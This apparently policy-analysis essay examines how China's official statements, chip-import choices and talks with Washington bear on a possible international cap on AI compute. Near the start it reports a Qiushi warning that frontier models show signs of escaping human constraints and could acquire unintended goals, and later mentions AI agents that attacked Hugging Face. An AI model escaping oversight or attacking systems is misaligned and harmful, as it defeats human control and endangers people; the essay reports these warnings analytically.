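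Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might acquire goals that people did not intend and could threaten human survival. Qing also describes automated attacks on the water and power systems of several cities in 2026, and warns that errors by military algorithms could quickly escalate a conflict. According to Qing, no country can manage such risks alone.

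*Qiushi*'s warning that AI might threaten human survival is some evidence that parts of the Party take loss of control seriously. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the warning was probably not written mainly to criticize Washington. But its editors know that foreign analysts read it too, so the warning may be partly meant for them. The warning also does not show that the leadership would make large sacrifices to reduce the danger.

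The third argument is about rivalry. Without naming the United States, Qing accuses certain countries of stretching the idea of national security, repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and building exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing says these practices widen the gap between rich and poor countries and destroy trust between the major powers, which hinders cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing thus presents export controls as both an injustice to the poor and an obstacle to safety, so a Chinese diplomat could use the argument with almost any audience.

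Qing proposes a different remedy for each of the three problems, and none of them is a limit on compute. Qing wants poor countries to get more compute. To deal with the danger, Qing calls for better monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. The essay does not define these lines, and although they could in principle be set in FLOP, nothing in it suggests that. Qing also wants countries to stop putting their own security above that of others.

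The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities is also missing. The nearest equivalent is a call for governance that starts from countries' different stages of development and respects each state's right to choose a model suited to its national conditions. This resembles the Paris Agreement's phrase about different national circumstances, but Qing uses it to reject a single regulatory template, not to ask for lighter duties under shared rules. Taken literally, that objection would apply to a uniform ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as much as to one that held China back.

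Qing also recommends starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so that countries build trust before they attempt anything harder. Letting foreign inspectors count chips would be close to the most sensitive. Climate change left time for this gradual approach, but if AI improves as quickly as the essay suggests, it could become dangerous before governments move beyond subjects like flood forecasting.

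### "Development is paramount"

The slowdown debate resumed in early December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. By then, Amodei and Altman had said that their companies had slowed down internally. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, disagreed with their call to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) takes the remarks from the South China Morning Post, so the account is second-hand.

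Gao argued in his speech that regulators should not hold back AI's progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Kanchwala doesn't report that Gao appealed to China's poverty or its right to catch up, and an American executive who opposed regulation could have made the same argument.

Gao did say that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. One of Amodei's November proposals was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. The two men disagree about slowing AI in general but seem to worry most about fairly similar kinds of systems.

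They would still have to decide how to recognise such a system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, Gao's rule might not take effect until the dangerous system already exists. This is the standard argument for limiting compute, which inspectors can measure before a training run begins. Kanchwala doesn't report that Xue drew that conclusion.

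Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for a law requiring developers to report incidents. But regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash, so the comparison works less well for an accident from which nobody could recover.

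These are senior advisers rather than negotiators, but their remarks show that some Chinese experts who reject a slowdown will still discuss narrower limits. Readers could easily miss this in a headline about Chinese leaders rejecting the American call.

### How much the words reveal

The arguments change with the audience:

| Speaker | Main audience | Main argument | View of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
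| Xi, July | Foreign governments, especially poorer ones | Shared access, with safety | None stated |
| Commerce ministry, 9 September | Washington | American monopoly | Not asked |
| Foreign ministry, 14 September | The press | Openness, against threat narratives | Avoids the question |
| Global Times, September | Readers abroad | Containment of China | Hostile |
| Qing in *Qiushi*, November | Party officials | Inequality, danger and export controls | None stated |
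| Gao, December | AI specialists | Progress of the technology | Against, with exceptions |

China stresses fairness to poor countries most when it addresses those countries, and American dominance most when it answers Americans. We would expect this from competent diplomats whatever their government wanted. We also can't tell from these few prominent texts how often Chinese officials use each argument, which would take a systematic count across many speeches and audiences.

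The September replies reveal very little about motive, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks China's leaders are equally likely to care mainly about power or mainly about growth. If they care mainly about power, the chance that their officials would answer a proposal like Amodei's by complaining of American hegemony might be 90 per cent. If they care mainly about growth, the chance might still be 80 per cent, because the essay is so open to that complaint. After hearing the complaint, the observer should raise the probability of the power motive from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent.

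China's answer to the access offer, under which it would get American models and money but stay permanently behind in compute, would be much more informative. If a government that cared about power had a 90 per cent chance of refusing and one that cared about growth had a 20 per cent chance, a refusal would raise the probability of the power motive from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the reason a refusal is more informative applies generally. A government with either motive can complain of hegemony without giving anything up, but refusing the offer would mean giving up models and money.

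Public statements can still affect which terms China would accept. Because state media have denounced a slowdown as containment, Chinese leaders would find it awkward to sign an agreement that visibly kept China in second place. They could use the warning in *Qiushi* to justify restraint to their own officials as protection against a danger that every country faces. Both the denunciations and the warning make an equal limit easier to defend at home than an unequal one, even one that came with generous payments. The statements include no figure for such a limit and no indication of whether China would let foreign inspectors verify it.

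## What has China done under chip controls and in talks with Washington?

The United States has limited China's compute since 2022 by deciding which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. China never agreed to this limit, but in 2026 it kept out hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that it could have used.

### Four years of American limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of the machines needed to make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 to Chinese customers. It then designed versions of them with slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 BIS barred those too. Nvidia next designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

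In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set quotas on countries' imports of AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and Germany, could import chips without a quota, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy almost none. More than one hundred other countries could each import chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and each quota equaled roughly 50,000 H100s.

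This was in effect a per-country compute cap, but it had little in common with Kyoto. BIS ranked countries by how far Washington trusted them. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic quota as Switzerland, with 9 million. A government could double its quota by aligning its technology controls with American policy, but poorer countries got no extra quota for being poor. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

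American policy on chip sales to China kept changing. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Later that year it let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

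Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that the receiving data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or a few other countries. Data centres that already supply that much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

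Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, these chips would take about 38 days to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that MIRI's proposed agreement would allow. Washington has already set a limit, without Beijing having a say, on how much compute a Chinese company may rent in one place without special permission.

### What growth and independence would each predict

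A government in China's position that wanted only economic growth would respond to some American restrictions differently from one that would accept economic losses to gain independence from the United States. Both would respond to other restrictions in the same way.

| Response | Seeking only growth | Seeking independence |
|---|---|---|
| Support for domestic chips | Some, as insurance | As much as it can afford |
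| Limits on permitted Nvidia imports | None, except to protect a young industry | Tight |
| Controls on rare earth exports | A bargaining chip, to trade for lower tariffs | A lasting threat |
| Use of overseas data centres | Wherever they are cheapest | As little as possible |

China's support for domestic chips is consistent with either government. China set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and put 344 billion yuan into the fund's third round in 2024. South Korea and Taiwan also built chip industries with state help. The controls then gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that has nothing to do with national power. A company that has seen Washington block a chip in April and release it in July will want a second supplier. By July 2026 Chinese companies were moving more of their spending from Nvidia to domestic suppliers (Li,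 2026, *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*).

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

The two governments should behave differently when the rival offers chips better than any made at home. Washington made such an offer in early 2026 when it approved the H200 for China, and Beijing restricted Chinese firms from buying it, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

AsiaOne reports, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the chips still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, with more memory. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the stockpile would have added about 30 per cent. The stockpile has more than seven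 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, but Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips badly. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. In July, Beijing was considering approvals for up to 200,000 chips, less than half the number Chinese firms had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

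Beijing allowed some H200 chips into the country. Feng reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts described the policy as a temporary way to ease a shortage of chips for training models while domestic chipmakers caught up. Officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for running models. The first deliveries arrived in August, and several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Their American licences are thought to allow up to 100,000 each, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

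A government that wanted as much growth as possible this year, or wanted to close the gap with the United States as fast as possible, would have let in all 600,000. The refusal therefore counts against the simplest versions of both the development and security framings. It makes more sense for a government that is willing to be weaker now to depend less on its rival later.

China could also behave this way to protect its domestic industry. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may be a lost sale for Huawei, and engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Suppose China makes 100 units of compute a year and could import another 300. Suppose also that domestic output would grow by 30 per cent a year with imports but 60 per cent without them, partly because domestic chipmakers would have guaranteed customers.

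Refusing imports would leave China with 100 units in the first year instead of 400. From the fifth year, the protected industry would produce more each year than China would get from imports and domestic chips combined if it accepted imports, and China's cumulative total would be higher from the seventh. If Washington cut off the imports after two years, refusal would pull ahead in the fifth. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows why a patient government might refuse good chips even if it cared only about growth, and American reversals strengthen that case.

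China's conduct in 2026 looks more like preparation for a long industrial rivalry than for a sprint. Leaders who expected superintelligence to settle the contest within three years would not choose a policy that takes five or seven years to produce results. Chinese leaders might be wrong about the pace of AI, or the economic ministries might have chosen the policy without considering it.

Fear of sabotage is another possible motive. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track H20 chips or disable them remotely. This is a much narrower security concern than relative power, and a treaty with trusted hardware might address it.

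Two details fit a wish to protect Chinese firms, or a fear of sabotage, better than a general wish for independence. James reports that most of each company's H200 allowance must stay outside the mainland, apparently as a condition of Chinese approval. Washington can reach chips in a foreign data centre more easily than chips in Shanghai, so a government worried mainly about dependence should have preferred them at home. AsiaOne adds that in October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, it will be accepting a very large purchase from an American supplier while still protecting the top of the market for Chinese firms.

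Judging by this episode, if a treaty capping AI compute compensated China with American chips, Beijing might accept only small amounts of them. Chinese negotiators would probably value chipmaking machines more, but the United States has also restricted those since 2022 and would find it harder to supply them without losing its lead.

### Minerals and rented machines

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In 2025 China restricted exports of these metals in response to American tariffs, cutting supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced much wider controls, with case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI research with military potential.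 After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month, China suspended the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it.

That swap is one of the few technology bargains the two governments have struck. It resembles arms control more than burden-sharing. Both governments gave up their newest restrictions at the same time, and China's leverage came from its ability to hurt American industry. China did not ask for a longer deadline or a lighter duty on the grounds that it was poorer.

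China's motive is less clear. Even a government that wanted only growth might have threatened to withhold minerals, then dropped the threat in exchange for lower tariffs. Continued shortages fit that explanation less well. In September 2026, almost a year after the truce, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". China may have been holding some supply back as leverage, although slow licensing could also have caused the shortages.

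China's use of overseas data centres suggests a government willing to put growth ahead of independence. Companies rented good chips where they could find them, and their models improved sooner, but the machines stood in countries open to American pressure. Washington applied that pressure in the November rule, under which BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Beijing seems to have cared less about dependence when private companies carried the risk abroad than when it affected the market for chips at home.

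### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

While the chip dispute continued, the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. That is a natural view for an American official, but China could equally have wanted the talks because it feared an accident or because negotiating with the United States confirms its rank.

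After Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

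The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, an American official could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and practice using the channel would help.

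The channel would not help enforce a compute cap, because it carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government with a secret training programme would not report it. In Gan's terms, a telephone line between capitals does not raise the rate at which inspectors find cheating.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

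Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent's department had written the rule with the National Security Council, so the same department was arranging talks on shared danger while restricting China's supply of compute. China had broken off nuclear talks over American arms for Taiwan, but it kept talking about AI despite the new chip restriction. This suggests that Beijing saw some value in the AI talks or did not want to spoil a summit it was hosting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

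The two governments described the outcome on AI differently. Xi said they should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Xinhua's article does not mention military decisions.

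Some such understanding is plausible, because Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, and its scope is unclear because he referred once to "any military decisions" and another time to major operations. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first rule but not the second. Neither government has published a text or described a way to check compliance.

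Neither government has announced a limit on compute, training runs or numbers of chips. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

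China has given up very little in these talks. It can answer phone calls and endorse human control without giving up any chips, factories or models. The talks are therefore weaker evidence of what China would accept under a cap than its treatment of the H200, where it gave something up. They do show which subjects the two governments can discuss. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability more durable.

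### Fairness between equals

In wider forums, China talks about access, training and computing power for poorer countries, as its speeches and the new World AI Cooperation Organization show. Its talks with Washington cover incidents, tests, human control and military crises. China could have raised development there too, by asking for access to chips as a condition of cooperation on safety or for help in meeting testing standards, but the published outcomes include neither request.

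That omission is hard to interpret because the Americans set much of the agenda. Stan reports that the United States proposed the alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Any Chinese officials who hoped to discuss computing power for Africa would have found the Americans unwilling. Chinese officials may also have raised chips in private, since Ng lists chips among the unresolved disputes.

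In September the two leaders agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). "Strategic stability" is an old term from nuclear arms control, where it means that neither side gains by striking first. Here it covers the whole relationship, including trade and narcotics control. The White House also put fairness and reciprocity in the title of its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

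Reciprocity means that each side does for the other what the other does for it, whereas the climate treaties ask more of the richer country. If China wanted differentiated treatment on AI, it would have reason to avoid the word "reciprocity", because an American negotiator could quote it back. As a slogan for the whole relationship, the phrase commits neither country to anything, and Trump uses it mainly about tariffs. But Beijing could readily use it to argue against a freeze that would leave the United States with several times China's compute. It would be weak support for the argument that China should have a higher ceiling because it is poorer.

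### How specialists read Chinese policy

Scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about what unifies it, and some see it mainly as an economic programme. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, set targets under an "AI Plus" initiative for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how many people and businesses use AI, with no mention of a race to superintelligence. They fit Jeffrey Ding's argument that power comes from spreading a technology through the economy, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans largely invented the story that China is racing to build superintelligence.

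The chips in Hong Kong support this view up to a point, since a government racing to build the most capable model would be unlikely to leave them in a warehouse. But the same evidence also counts against the view that Beijing wants applications above all, because H200s could have run many of them. Defenders of the economic reading can reply that Chinese chips are good enough for running models, and that a domestic supply will make AI cheaper in the long run. That reply depends on Huawei making enough chips, and Epoch AI's estimates give reason to doubt that it will in the next few years.

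Others see a contest for strategic power. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen concluded from Chinese documents and meetings with Chinese officials and executives that the country's leadership considered AI critical to military and economic competition. He also found that some officials worried about an arms race. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

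People who hold this view answer the evidence about applications by saying that a state gets the money, data and engineers for military power from its factories and hospitals. They can explain the decision to refuse H200 chips as patience, since a country that expects decades of rivalry should not build its army's AI on an enemy's chips. But patience can explain almost anything. If accepting the chips would also have counted as evidence that China seeks power, refusing them does not test the theory. American strategy documents also speak of dominance in AI, and people don't conclude from them that Washington has no interest in growth.

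A third group thinks the question separates two goals, security and development, that Beijing pursues together. Tai Ming Cheung's *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) describes a "techno-security state" under Xi, in which the leadership builds technology and national security as a single project. Xi says that security is the precondition for development and that development guarantees security. At an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, as well as a strong focus on applications. On this reading, the other two groups each emphasize only one of these priorities.

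Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how confident it feels about China's technology and how much it worries about the economy. The control they describe is mostly over companies and content at home, which is a different matter from rivalry with the United States. But their finding suggests that the balance between development and security can shift within a few years, and that a forecast based on the policy of 2026 could be out of date by the time a treaty is ready.

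The third reading can become impossible to disprove, because every policy serves development or security and so fits a government that wants both. To be useful, the theory has to predict which aim gives way when they conflict. In the H200 case, one of the few such conflicts in public view, Beijing compromised by admitting some chips for training, where Chinese alternatives were weakest, and keeping most out. This fits a government that weighs both aims better than it fits either of the imaginary governments in the table, although a government that only wanted to protect its chipmakers while they caught up might have done much the same.

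The remote-access rule will test these readings again. By 17 February 2027 many Chinese companies may lose compute they now rent abroad, which would make the chips in Hong Kong more valuable to them. If Beijing's policy is economic, we should expect it to let those chips in, at least until Huawei can supply more. If independence comes first, we should expect it to keep them out and accept slower progress. A few more licences for training, with the rest of the stockpile still in storage, would support the view that Beijing is pursuing both aims at once.
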